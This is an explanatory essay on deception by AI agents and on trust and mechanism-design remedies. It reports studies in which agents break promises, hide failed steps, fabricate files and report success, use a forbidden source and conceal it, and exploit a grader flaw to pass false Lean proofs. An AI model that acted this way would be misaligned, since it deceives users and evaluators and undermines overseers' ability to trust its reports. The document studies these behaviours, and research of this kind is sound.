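Within a model family, the smallest model broke the fewest promises. The larger Qwen3 model broke nearly twice as many as the smaller one and took selfish opportunities five times as often. GPT-5 nano likewise broke fewer promises than GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. There is no clear pattern between families. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model, often broke promises in ways that would have helped neither itself nor the group.

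The small models may have kept more promises because they were worse at arithmetic. In games with two possible actions, nearly all the models noticed when they would gain by breaking a promise. They mostly missed such chances in games where they had to choose a number and work out which one would gain them the most. In about 27 per cent of its decisions, Qwen3 30B kept a promise when breaking it would have helped the model and harmed nobody, while GPT-5 mini hardly ever did. If so, more capable models will break more promises simply because they are better at noticing when they would gain by it, and a small model's honesty is a poor guide to how a larger one will behave.

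All the models in these five studies date from 2024 or 2025. Nobody has yet tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, which are stronger than any of the models studied, in these games and markets.

### Are the agents only playing a part?

Sceptics can reply that the models were acting. A language model's training text describes many games, dishonest salesmen and economics experiments, so when a researcher sets up such a scene, the model may continue it in the expected way. Among Us is the clearest case, because an impostor has to deceive the other players to play well. Even Erlei and Meub, whose wording was otherwise neutral, instructed GPT-5.1 to "pretend" to be a participant with a given role, told it "Do not break character", and asked it to find a strategy. Lei and colleagues went further and told their sellers that they could advertise falsely.

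Shi also found that the share of agents' deception that was planned depended heavily on the set-up. It was more than 96 per cent when agents had to make announcements, but below 5 per cent when the same models shared a goal and could say what they liked. One experiment therefore cannot establish a model's general rate of premeditated lying.

But role-play does not explain everything. Every seller in the repair markets was told to stay in character, yet those with a fairness goal hardly cheated, so the instruction alone cannot have caused the cheating. GPT-5.1, given no goal, may still have assumed that a participant in an economics experiment is there to make money. Acting alone also does not easily explain the results from the online market. A model playing a ruthless trader, with permission to advertise falsely and $54 a round to gain, should have lied in far more than 13 per cent of its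 sales.

The objection is stronger against the claim that a model is disposed to deceive in any situation, since one scripted scene is weak evidence for that. It matters less when judging whether a buyer's agent can rely on a seller's agent. Companies also give their agents a role and a goal in writing, so it makes little difference whether the seller's agent is acting.

To find out which part of the prompt matters, researchers would have to vary one part at a time, by removing the instruction to stay in character, stating that honesty is expected, or changing the payoffs so that lying gives no advantage. Erlei and Meub varied the objective, Bhandary and colleagues varied the permission to lie, and in both cases a line or two of text changed behaviour substantially. This supports the view that these are prompt effects, but it also means that whoever writes an agent's instructions has a good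 deal of control over how honest it is.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. A September 2026 Reuters review of more than 200 documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived, copied themselves or tested their limits, mostly in controlled experiments.

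## Do agents on the same team mislead each other?

Agents that share a task ordinarily gain nothing by lying to one another, unlike a seller that profits by billing a customer for a repair it never did. Yet language-model agents often claim to have finished work they have not done, even when their instructions give them no reason to. If they have a motive, it probably comes from their training.

### How training can add a goal that nobody wrote

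In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio traces such behaviour to the two stages of AI training. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and picks up patterns from people who were pursuing their own goals. It then goes through reinforcement learning, and afterwards keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Those rewards depend on what a grader notices and approves of, and graders can miss things. Bengio says that models "seek" things as shorthand for this mechanism, not as a claim about human-like intent.

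A hypothetical example shows how this could favour false reports. Suppose a tool breaks in 30 of every 100 training tasks, and a grader who reads only the final report gives one point for each task that looks finished. An agent that admits its failures scores 70, while one that invents the missing results scores 100. If the grader catches half of the inventions and gives no points for them, the second agent still scores 85, and the first stays at 70 because admitted failures get no points either. At that detection rate, inventing results scores higher unless the grader deducts at least one point for each invention it catches or gives at least half a point for each admitted failure.

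According to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), benchmarks often give a failed run the same score whether or not the agent lies about it. Sometimes the agent that lies scores higher. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to forward an email containing a return label but could not read the attachment. One agent said so. Another wrote its own "return label" file under the original name, sent it, and reported success, and it got the higher score for completing the task.

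Training on results alone can also teach a model to break rules. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on search tasks in which a forbidden source held the right answers. The models used that source in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks before training and more than 99 per cent afterwards. They hid this by passing the result off as an ordinary web search in only 5 to 15 per cent of tasks.

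### Agents that hide a failed step

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (December 2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested what agents do when a task turns out to be impossible. They gave 11 models 200 short office tasks and sabotaged each task, for example by disabling the tool that opens files. The instructions did not encourage lying or threaten the agent. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's answer disclosed the problem.

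| Obstacle | What counted as deception | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file will not open | Answering without mentioning this | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the information | Answering without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file will not open, but a similar one will | Using the similar file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
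| The document does not exist online | Not reporting the failed download | 58.4% | 0–82.5% |

(The paper gives 60.7 per cent as the last average, but its figures for the 11 models average 58.4.)

Agents also invented the document and saved it under the requested name in 22 per cent of cases in the first download task and 45 per cent in the second. These figures exclude files that contained any hint that they were placeholders. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less deceptive, reported every missing document but hid 72.5 per cent of the failures caused by the missing download tool.

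Instructions against this behaviour greatly reduced it but did not stop it. Guo and colleagues, who describe the effect as limited, told three of the models not to guess or simulate results, and to report any problem. The share of cases in which the agents hid the problem fell from 64 to 25 per cent for one model, from 83 to 50 for another and from 78 to 30 for the third.

The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on everyday tasks such as shopping and email, and did not count an honestly reported failure as deception. Their judge found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in the cases it could decide, and little by GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. In one task, it used up its search quota and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

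Claude Opus 5 did far worse in *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of 1,532 tasks. Each task has two versions with the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version makes only routine demands, while the other adds an inducement to deceive: a threat, a reward, a gap in the checking, or a demand that conflicts with honest reporting. The table gives the average deception rate for nine models, with the range in brackets.

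| Task | Neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% (2–24%) | 51% (27–81%) |
| Writing and testing code | 10% (2–22%) | 37% (11–68%) |
| Long projects with progress reports | 31% (2–58%) | 87% (48–100%) |

The neutral column is more relevant to agents on the same team, because nobody had given the agents it covers anything to gain. Claude Opus 5 had the highest neutral rate on long projects, at 58 per cent. This differs so much from its result in *AgentDecept* that neither figure can be a general measure of the model's honesty. The two studies used different tasks and judges.

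Grok 4.5 deceived in only 3 per cent of neutral long projects but in nearly all of those with an inducement. But in tool-use tasks, raising the number of inducements from one to four cut Claude Opus 5's deception rate from 59 to 19 per cent and increased its rate of open refusal from 24 to 57 per cent. Xu and colleagues suggest that a heavy-handed prompt makes the intended deception obvious.

### Could the agents just be confused?

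Many of these reports may have a less sinister explanation. Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours fluent, complete answers, and that an error message is only a brief note among much other text. An agent may treat it as a minor glitch and carry on. The answer format matters too. A multiple-choice answer, for example, leaves no room to report that a file would not open. When the researchers stopped requiring a set format, the same three models hid failures 22.5 to 40 percentage points less often.

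Agents doing real work make many false reports that look like overconfidence. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction because each began with a comment. The agent had done real work and may simply not have checked whether it worked. The 37 per cent includes such claims whether or not the agent had any sign that they were false, so it is not a rate of lying.

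Confusion does not explain all of the misreporting, though. Some of the records that Guo and colleagues published contain a line such as "Dose found: None", followed by a confidently stated dose. Explicit instructions would not have helped so much if the agents had been unable to tell that a step had failed. A merely incompetent agent should also misreport about equally often in both versions of a *DECEPEVAL* task, but misreporting rose sharply in the version with an inducement.

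Obedience may explain part of that rise, because some of the added demands are close to requests for a false report. In one, a department wants the agent to preserve its original conclusion without reopening the review. The evidence suggests that the false reports were often more than mistakes, since the agents had the information they needed to report honestly. But a trained habit of producing work that looks finished would explain most of the neutral results without any aim to deceive.

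### When the report goes to another agent

All these reports went to users or evaluators, so they are not direct evidence that an agent would mislead a coordinating agent, but there are reasons to expect it. A coordinator usually assigns work in writing, much as a user does, and the worker can run into the same problems, such as a broken tool. A coordinator that reads only the worker's summary knows no more than the user did. But it can read a long log of the worker's actions more easily than a person can, and may notice that the summary does not match.

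Programming agents already depend on such reports. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent resuming a project in a new session relies on records of what earlier agents did. If three agents in turn each wrote a report as unreliable as those in the researchers' sample, and their errors were independent, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that at least one report contained a false or unsupported claim.

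*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct measurement, using a simulation of a coordinator and two exploring drones. In each round the coordinator sent the first drone four map cells with their true values, which ranged from −1 to 2. The first drone passed these on to the second, which could not check them and chose a cell to explore. The first drone then chose from the rest. Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

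In eight games, 72 of the 128 values the first drone passed on (56 per cent) were false. In the first round of the one game the paper prints in full, the cells were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the first drone reported the 2 as 0 and the 1 as 2. The second drone took the cell worth 1, which left the best cell for the first. The team scored 3, the same as if the first drone had told the truth and the second had taken the best cell.

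Putting the team first did not prevent this lie, because the lie did not lower the team's score. So a small private interest can be enough to make an agent lie to a teammate when the team's score doesn't depend on which agent gets what. But the researchers wrote that interest into the instructions, so the experiment does not show that goals learned in training have the same effect. It also measured only what one worker told another, not what a worker told its coordinator.

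### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents on the same team cheated, though no instruction encouraged it. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates, so they asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The agents could use a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever a solution passed the automatic grader, the system added it to the library for the other agents to study. The instructions forbade cheating and threatened "zero credit", but only the grader enforced the ban.

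In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely proved 37 of the conjectures. Then one agent, which had already had to work around a fault in the grader, found a more serious flaw that let it change the meaning of a conjecture to make it trivially true without changing the wording that the grader checked. The false solution went into the library, other agents copied the method, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. About 14 per cent of the agents cheated, and about a quarter objected by auditing solutions, boycotting the work or filing complaints.

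The agents were clearly rewarded for passing a check instead of for the result. It is less clear that they deceived one another. A false solution in the library presented an unproven conjecture to the rest of the team as proven, and the grader's approval made this more believable. But an agent that copied the method had presumably seen how it worked, so it had learned a trick without being misled. The grader was the main target, and agents that trusted its verdict without reading the solution were most at risk of being misled.

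Bengio argues that agents trained to seek rewards also have reason to communicate and collaborate when their goals overlap. *Liquid intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a similar explanation for other incidents in 2026, in which copies of the same model worked together. It accepts that this explanation could be right but calls it "empirically weak". The DeepMind experiment does little to settle this, because the library automatically gave every agent a working example, so the agents that cheated did not need to conspire.

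A goal learned in training also doesn't fully explain who cheated. All 100 agents ran on the same model and had the same ban on cheating, yet most did not cheat, and more objected than took part. The agents had different mathematical personas and had seen different messages, which may have led some to focus on passing the check and others on protecting the result. This was also a single run, so the 14 per cent could easily be different in another.

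## How should an agent decide which messages to believe?

An agent can check a claim if it receives a whole proof or a full log of a colleague's work, but often it receives only the claim. For example, a buyer's agent that asks whether a seller can do a job gets the same "yes" whether the seller is right, mistaken or lying, so it has to use what it knows about sellers to decide how far to believe the answer.

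### How much a "yes" should count

Suppose an agent asks 100 others in a directory whether they can summarise contracts, and half of them can. Each one checks its own ability before answering, and the check is right 90 per cent of the time. If they all answer honestly, 45 skilled agents and 5 unskilled ones say "yes", so an agent that says "yes" is 90 per cent likely to have the skill.

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 agents say "yes" whether or not they have the skill, and that half of them do. They give 20 true answers and 20 false ones, while the 60 honest agents give 27 true "yes" answers and 3 false ones. Only 47 of the 70 "yes" answers are true, so a "yes" makes the skill about 67 per cent likely. A "no" is as informative as before, because only honest agents say it. This method of revising an estimate using evidence is called Bayes' rule.

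| The 100 sellers | True "yes" answers | True "no" answers |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| 40 always say "yes", and half of them have the skill | 47 of 70 (67%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| 40 always say "yes", and none of them has the skill | 45 of 86 (52%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

The last row is probably more realistic, since a seller without the skill has more reason to lie. A "yes" is then little more reliable than a coin toss. A "no" also becomes less reliable, because most unskilled sellers no longer say it, so a larger share of the "no" answers comes from skilled sellers that misjudge themselves.

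Whether to act on a "yes" depends on the stakes. If a good summary gains the buyer 10 and a bad one loses it 30, the buyer should hire only when the seller is more than 75 per cent likely to have the skill. It should therefore hire when all the sellers are honest and refuse in the other two cases, so honest sellers lose business because of the liars.

### Error or lie?

The direction of a falsehood is evidence about its cause, because lies tend to favour the speaker's interest while random errors do not. In the middle row of the table, 23 sellers falsely say "yes", and 20 of them always say "yes". If the buyer hires a seller and finds that its "yes" was false, there is therefore an 87 per cent chance that the seller is a habitual liar. A seller that says "no" but turns out to have the skill must have made an honest mistake. The sender's interest is similarly evidence about whether to believe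 a message in the first place.

However, honest mistakes can follow a pattern. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who wrongly believes there was a bribe and therefore ignores the linesman's reports. Such a referee will keep making the same kind of mistake in good faith. A language model's honest mistakes about its own skills, which Mittal considers common, are more of a problem for buyers, because an overconfident seller errs in its own favour, just as a liar does.

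If half of the honest sellers that lack the skill sincerely think they have it, they give 15 false "yes" answers alongside the liars' 20, and the chance that a false "yes" came from a liar falls from 87 to 57 per cent. Knowing that a false answer was "yes" then hardly helps the buyer tell a lie from an honest mistake.

For a single purchase, the buyer only needs to know how often a seller's "yes" is true, not whether the false ones are mistakes or lies. The difference matters when the buyer decides what to do next. An honest seller that learns of its mistake has a reason to correct its answer, while a liar has a reason to look for a buyer that hasn't heard about the lie. An honest seller's error rate should also stay about the same for a larger order of the same kind, but a liar's may change.

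### Keeping a record

A buyer can also learn about a particular seller from its past conduct. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004), a survey of the field, defines trust as a belief that another party will do what it says, or return a favour, when it could gain by not doing so. An agent can form that belief from its own dealings with the other party or from what others report.

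The simplest way to turn a record into a number is the beta formula:

chance that the next report is true = (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

The score is the average estimate of reliability for someone who started out thinking every level of reliability equally likely. A stranger scores 1/2. One true report raises the score to 2/3, while one false report lowers it to 1/3. A seller with 9 true reports out of 10 scores 10/12, or 83 per cent, and one with 90 out of 100 scores 91/102, or 89 per cent. Both sellers have the same success rate, but the second scores higher because there is more evidence about it.

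The formula measures accuracy, not motive, but a buyer can partly account for motive by keeping separate records for claims that favour the seller and claims that don't. Suppose "yes" favours the seller, and the seller has said "yes" 20 times, 12 of them truthfully, and "no" 20 times, always truthfully. Its overall score is 33/42, or 79 per cent. With separate records, its next "yes" scores only 13/22, or 59 per cent, and its next "no" scores 21/22, or 95 per cent.

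*Honesty, Trust, and Rational Communication in Multiagent Semi-Competitive Environments* (Lam, 2004) describes a receiver that calculates how persuasive a message is from its trust in the sender, its attitude to risk and what it would gain by believing the message. It acts on the message if the result exceeds a threshold that Lam calls stubbornness. The receiver becomes more stubborn when it is cheated. It becomes less stubborn when it has believed nothing for a long time, because an agent that never acts on messages may never find out which of them were true. In Lam's simulations, agents that adapted in this way did much better than agents using other existing models. Lam's senders make a matching calculation, and are more tempted to lie to a receiver with a reputation for being easy to deceive.

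### When a mismatch is not a lie

Many trust models lower an agent's score whenever what it said differs from what happened. In a model by Mark Witkowski and others, described in the survey by Ramchurn and colleagues, agents trade network capacity. If a customer doesn't use all the capacity it asked for, the supplier trusts it less, on the grounds that it dishonestly overstated its needs. But the customer may have forecast its needs poorly.

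Gómez, Carbó and Benac Earle point out that a mismatch may also reflect different standards. One buyer's agent might call a travel agent "good" because it is cheap, while another might use the word only if the seats are good. Even a plain question can have more than one honest answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that an agent unsure of a fact could take a question as asking either what it believes or how likely it thinks each possibility is. Two sellers that are both 70 per cent sure of finishing by Friday could then honestly reply "yes" and "probably".

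REGRET, a model by Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra, reduces this problem by rating each aspect of a deal separately. A buyer can give a seller −0.5 for its delivery date and +1 for its price, and agents can share definitions of "good". A receiver can also correct for a consistent difference between a reviewer's scores and its own without deciding what caused it. If the reviewer's scores are always two points higher, the receiver can subtract two. This works equally well for a generous reviewer and for a liar that always exaggerates by the same amount, though a liar that notices the correction can exaggerate more.

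### Should an agent believe what others say about others?

A buyer that asks other agents about a seller has to decide whether to believe them too. Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, tested this with 100 simulated agents that each had 500 packages to deliver from a central depot. An agent could ask another at the depot to take a package along with its own, which usually cost the helper less than it saved the other agent. Selfish agents asked for help but never gave it. Helpful agents decided by this formula:

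probability of helping = 1 / (1 + e^((cost − β × average cost − balance) / τ))

The balance is the cost the agent has saved through the other's help minus the cost of the help it has given in return. β sets how generous the agent is towards strangers, and τ sets how gradually the probability of helping changes. With β = 2, τ = 0.75 and an average cost of 2, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of helping a stranger when helping costs 4. If its balance with the other agent is −3, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

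When these helpful agents relied only on their own experience, they did worse than the selfish ones, because each had to be exploited before it learned. Sen therefore let each helpful agent replace its own balance with the sum of the balances that others reported. The table shows the results for β = 2.

| Opinions that helpful agents counted | What selfish agents reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
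| None | Nothing | Selfish agents did better in every mix |
| Everyone's | The truth | Selfish agents could exploit the others much less |
| Everyone's | False complaints about agents that had helped them | Cooperation collapsed when liars exceeded about 50% |
| Everyone's | The same complaints, plus praise for one another | Liars overwhelmed the helpful agents above about 20% |
| Only those of agents that had helped them | Either kind of lie | Helpful agents resisted both |

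The colluding liars did far more damage because praising one another got them deliveries without having to help in return. Each reported a balance of 10 for any agent that had not helped it. Twenty of them could therefore add about 190 points to a fellow liar's total, while making a delivery for another agent never added more than 5 to the helper's work. At worst, the helpful agents did about 75 per cent more work than if they had delivered everything alone. When half the agents were liars and the helpful agents listened only to proven helpers, the helpful agents finished in an average of 1,630 units of time, against 1,944 for the liars and roughly 2,000 for an agent working alone.

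This filter takes time to work. The selfish agents did slightly better when there were fewer than about 100 deliveries per agent. They also did better in a group of 500, where each could exploit many helpers a little. The filter also assumes that helpful agents are honest. Sen acknowledges that a helpful agent might speak badly of a good partner to keep that partner's help for itself, and suggests learning separately how helpful and how truthful each agent is. The experiment's liars were also easier to filter out because they never did any favours. Other agents would have listened to a liar that first helped with a few packages.

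### How agents cheat a record

False ratings distort a seller's record most directly, but missing ratings distort it too. Suppose 70 of a seller's 100 customers are satisfied and all of them rate it, while only 10 of the other 30 do. The beta formula gives the seller a score of 87 per cent, but would give 70 per cent if every customer had left a rating. In the online market that Lei and colleagues simulated, buyers could likewise choose which purchases to rate, if any. A model by Bin Yu and Munindar Singh treats a missing rating as uncertainty, which avoids counting it as positive, but the model assumes that every witness is honest. Michael Schillo and others instead had agents learn how likely each witness was to lie.

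A seller with a bad record can also return under a new name. If 2 of its 10 reports were true, it scores 25 per cent, and a new name raises that to 50. The buyer could remove this incentive by giving strangers a lower starting score, for instance by adding 10 instead of 2 to the bottom of the formula. A stranger then scores 10 per cent, less than the 15 per cent the bad seller would have under its old name. But this also penalises honest newcomers, since one with ten true reports out of ten now scores only 55 per cent instead of 92.

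The hardest method to counter is to behave well until the stakes are high. Sen describes an agent that helps with a small task and then asks for a large favour in return. Likewise, the supplier's agent that lies only about large orders can reach a score of 98 per cent by filling 50 small ones, and that record would be accurate. The buyer is wrong to treat honesty about small orders as evidence about a large one. The buyer could count only orders of a similar size, but then it would have no relevant record to judge the supplier by. Or it could increase its orders gradually, so that the supplier never stands to gain much more from a lie than it has already passed up by being honest.

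### When every seller claims the skill

Reputation takes time to build, and a buyer choosing from a public directory may know nothing about the sellers. Mittal argues that such a directory is a market for lemons, a term from economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper about markets, such as the used car market, where only the seller knows the quality of the goods.

In Mittal's illustration, careful sellers give correct results 92 per cent of the time and careless ones 55 per cent. If half the sellers are careful, a buyer that can't tell them apart should expect correct results 73.5 per cent of the time, and will pay every seller a price based on that average. Being careful costs money, for a better model or for testing, but it earns nothing extra because a careless seller can publish the same entry for free. Careful sellers therefore cut their costs or leave, which lowers the average and the price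 buyers will pay, until only careless sellers remain. Mittal proves that no wording of the entry can prevent this, because every seller would send any message that earned more trust than the others.

The proposed remedies make a claim harder to fake.

- A description backed by evidence would replace the bare claim. It might state that an agent summarises indemnification clauses correctly 91 per cent of the time, on a named test of a given size and date, and less often for documents above 8,000 tokens (word fragments). It would also name the model version and expire after 30 days.
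- A test task is one whose answer the buyer already knows.
- A signed evaluation comes from a third party that runs a public test and publishes a record that others can reproduce. Many buyers can share it, which saves each from testing every seller.

Test tasks can be quite effective. If a buyer sets ten and requires at least nine correct answers, and sellers' errors are independent, a careful seller that is right 92 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance of passing, while a careless one that is right 55 per cent of the time has a 2 per cent chance. If there are equal numbers of each, a seller that passes is 97 per cent likely to be careful. However, about a fifth of careful sellers fail, and a seller that recognises the test could use a better model for it than for the real work.

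The remedies separate honest sellers from overclaimers when overclaiming costs more than it gains. Suppose buyers pay $92 for a job when they believe a seller is careful and $55 when they don't, so a careless seller gains $37 by passing as careful. A careless seller does better to be honest if faking its way through the evaluation would cost more than $37. A careful seller will take part only if the evaluation costs it less than $37. Future losses also count towards the cost of overclaiming. Mittal puts them at roughly δ/(1 − δ) × *p* × *g*, where δ is the seller's discount factor, *p* is the chance of detection in each round and *g* is the gain from overclaiming. If δ is 0.9, a chance of detection above one in nine would deter overclaiming even without an evaluation.

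The proof assumes that sellers know how good they are, which fits poorly with Mittal's view that overclaiming is usually sincere. A seller that wrongly believes it is careful won't be deterred by the difficulty of faking, because it doesn't think it is faking. It will take the test in good faith and probably fail. So evidence and tests should catch both errors and lies, but deterrence works only on sellers that know they are overclaiming.

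These conclusions rest on argument rather than measurement. Mittal ran a small simulation in which the market collapsed without the remedies and recovered once sellers lost more than they gained by overclaiming. The simulation used made-up reliability figures and no language models, so it could only illustrate the proof. Mittal also accepts that the remedies fail where nobody can check the answers or where sellers can discard their identities, and that a seller could bribe an evaluator.

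### How credulous are buying agents?

A directory full of false claims does less harm if buyers ignore them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tested whether buyers would do so in a simulated market. Language-model agents bought Mexican meals or building work for customers from agents representing businesses. Some businesses' descriptions contained false credentials, such as a place in the Michelin guide, or fake reviews and a claim to have 50,000 satisfied customers.

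The stronger models were hard to fool. GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 paid the dishonest businesses little more than they would have without the false claims, which had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. The false credentials and reviews did increase payments from two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o was also vulnerable.

This does not show that the stronger models could recognise a false claim. Bansal and colleagues did not test true credentials, so the agents may have ignored all credentials. If so, an honest restaurant's award would not help it either, and the lemons problem would remain. The false claims were also largely irrelevant to the task, which was to find a business with particular dishes and amenities at the lowest price. A false claim of outdoor seating, made to a customer who had asked for it, would have been a harder test. The agents did not shop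 carefully in general, since every model strongly favoured the first offer it received.

Later work also suggests that the resistance was narrow. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 agents, which are more capable than GPT-4.1, sometimes accepted loss-making deals because of invented claims that a human trader would probably have dismissed.

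## Can the rules be written so that telling the truth pays?

A buyer that has to judge which sellers to believe will sometimes be wrong. Designers can also change the rules for dealings between agents so that a seller gains nothing by lying. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory concerned with designing such rules. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports into an outcome, such as who gets a job and at what price. It is incentive compatible if no agent can do better by reporting falsely.

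### Separating the price from the bid

Rosenschein and Zlotkin introduce the idea with an imaginary telephone. When a customer dials a long-distance number, the phone requests a price per minute from each carrier's computer and gives the call to the lowest bidder. Suppose MCI would accept as little as 18 cents, AT&T 20 and Sprint 23.

If the phone pays the winner its own bid, MCI has a reason to bid more than 18. It might bid 21, guessing that nobody else will go below 22. If AT&T then bids 20, AT&T gets the call, although MCI could have carried it more cheaply. The carriers also have a reason to spend money finding out one another's costs.

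Now suppose the phone pays the winner the second-lowest bid. MCI bids 18 and receives 20. If it bid 19, it would still receive 20, because its bid decides only whether it wins. If it bid 21, it would lose the call and the 2 cents a minute it could have made. Bidding too low doesn't help either. Sprint could win the call by bidding 15, but it would receive only 18 and lose 5 cents a minute. Each carrier therefore does best to bid its true price, whatever the others bid.

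The customer pays 20 cents instead of 18, and Rosenschein and Zlotkin treat the difference as the cost of honest bidding. That comparison is a little unfair to the second-price rule, because MCI would not have bid 18 under a rule that paid the winner its own bid. If MCI had known its rivals' prices, it would have bid just under 20, and the customer would have paid about the same.

### The revelation principle

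Under the telephone mechanism, each agent reports its private information and does best by reporting it truthfully. According to the revelation principle, if any set of rules produces a certain result among self-interested agents, some mechanism of this kind produces the same result, so designers never have to consider other kinds. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) relies on this principle.

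To see why it holds, suppose that in an auction every carrier does best by adding 10 per cent to its true price. A new mechanism could ask for the true price, add the 10 per cent itself and then run the old auction. Lying to the new mechanism would have the same effect as adding the wrong percentage in the old auction, so a carrier would gain nothing by it.

This argument assumes that the agents would have found and followed their best strategy in the old auction, and that whoever runs the mechanism keeps to the rules. A carrier that has revealed a price of 18 must be able to count on receiving 20, or it will go back to overstating. The principle means that if no truthful mechanism achieves the desired outcome, no other mechanism will, but it doesn't guarantee that suitable rules exist.

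### The postmen and the weighted coin

Hiding a letter paid off for one of the delivery agents because of the kind of deal the two could make. The post office and seven addresses lie on a loop, one unit apart, so a full round is 8 units. Agent 1 has two letters, one for an address 1 unit from the post office and one for an address 3 units away in the opposite direction. Agent 2 has a letter for the far side of the loop. Each would travel 8 units alone. If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser delivers everything, so each travels 4 units on average.

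If agent 1 hides the nearer letter, it seems to face a trip of only 6. It can then refuse any deal that sends it on the full round of 8. The only split left is for agent 2 to deliver all the declared letters, while agent 1 secretly delivers the hidden one and travels 2.

The lie works because the agents can divide a handful of letters in only a few ways. To fix this, Rosenschein and Zlotkin propose an all-or-nothing deal, in which a weighted coin toss determines which agent delivers every letter. The coin's weight can take any value, so the agents can always adjust it instead of jumping to a different split.

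They choose the weight that maximizes the product of their declared gains. The mathematician John Nash showed that, under certain assumptions, only this rule meets a short list of conditions for a fair bargain, including that agents in identical positions gain equally. Let *p* be the chance that agent 1 does the full round.

- Agent 1 claims it would travel 6 alone, so its declared gain is 6 − 8*p*.
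- Agent 2 would travel 8 alone and does the round with probability 1 − *p*, so its gain is 8 − 8(1 − *p*), or 8*p*.

The product is 8*p* × (6 − 8*p*), or 48*p* − 64*p*². Its slope is 48 − 128*p*, which is zero when *p* = 3/8. Both declared gains are then 3. (They always add up to 6, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.)

Agent 1 now has a 3/8 chance of the full round, on which it passes the hidden letter's address anyway. Otherwise it still has to make its secret trip of 2. On average it travels

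3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25

which is more than the 4 it would have travelled if it had been honest.

### Which lies still pay

An agent can lie about its work in three ways. It can hide a real task by not declaring it. It can declare a phantom task, which doesn't exist and which the agent could not produce if asked. Or it can declare a decoy task, which doesn't exist either, but which the agent can create on demand, for instance by writing a note to "Dear Resident".

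A phantom letter can benefit the agent that invents it when the agents divide the letters between them. Suppose both have letters for the same two addresses, on separate roads, with round trips of 4 and 2. If they are honest, a coin toss decides who goes where, and each travels 3 on average. But suppose agent 1 invents a letter for an address 3 units beyond the nearer one. Agent 2 would have to travel 8 to deliver it, more than the 6 it would travel to deliver all its own letters, so agent 1 gets that road. It delivers only the real letters there and travels 2. Under an all-or-nothing deal, the same lie backfires. Agent 1 claims to face a trip of 12, which gives it a 3/4 chance of having to make all the deliveries, so it travels 4.5 on average instead of 3. One time in four, agent 2 has to make the deliveries and discovers that the letter is missing.

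Decoys are harder to defeat. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, agent 1's own round is 6, agent 2's is 4 and a joint round is 7. If both are honest, agent 1 does the joint round with probability 9/14 and travels 4.5 on average. If agent 1 instead declares a decoy, a fake letter to an address its own route already passes, its declared round stays at 6, but the joint round needs a detour that brings it to 9. Agent 1's chance of doing the joint round falls to 11/18. When chosen, it skips the fake letter and travels 7, so its average falls to 4.28. Agent 2 makes the detour when it is chosen, so its average rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

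Whether such a lie is possible depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Costs are subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. They are concave if an extra task never adds more cost to a long list than to a shorter list contained in it. The decoy breaks the second condition because it adds nothing to agent 1's own round but 2 to the joint one. Postmen whose roads form loops have subadditive costs. Costs are concave if the roads only branch, like a tree, or if the agents send faxes and pay once per connection.

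The table shows when each lie can benefit the agent that tells it. It also covers mixed deals, in which the agents divide the tasks into two shares and a weighted coin toss decides which agent gets which share.

| Deal | Lie | Subadditive costs | Concave costs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split | Hidden | Can pay | Can pay | A shorter declared round lets the liar refuse splits it dislikes |
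| Fixed split | Phantom | Can pay | Can pay | The partner refuses the long trip, so the liar gets the road it wants and keeps the fake task |
| Fixed split | Decoy | Can pay | Can pay | It works like a phantom |
| All-or-nothing | Hidden | Never pays | Never pays | Doing the hidden task separately costs at least as much as the lie saves |
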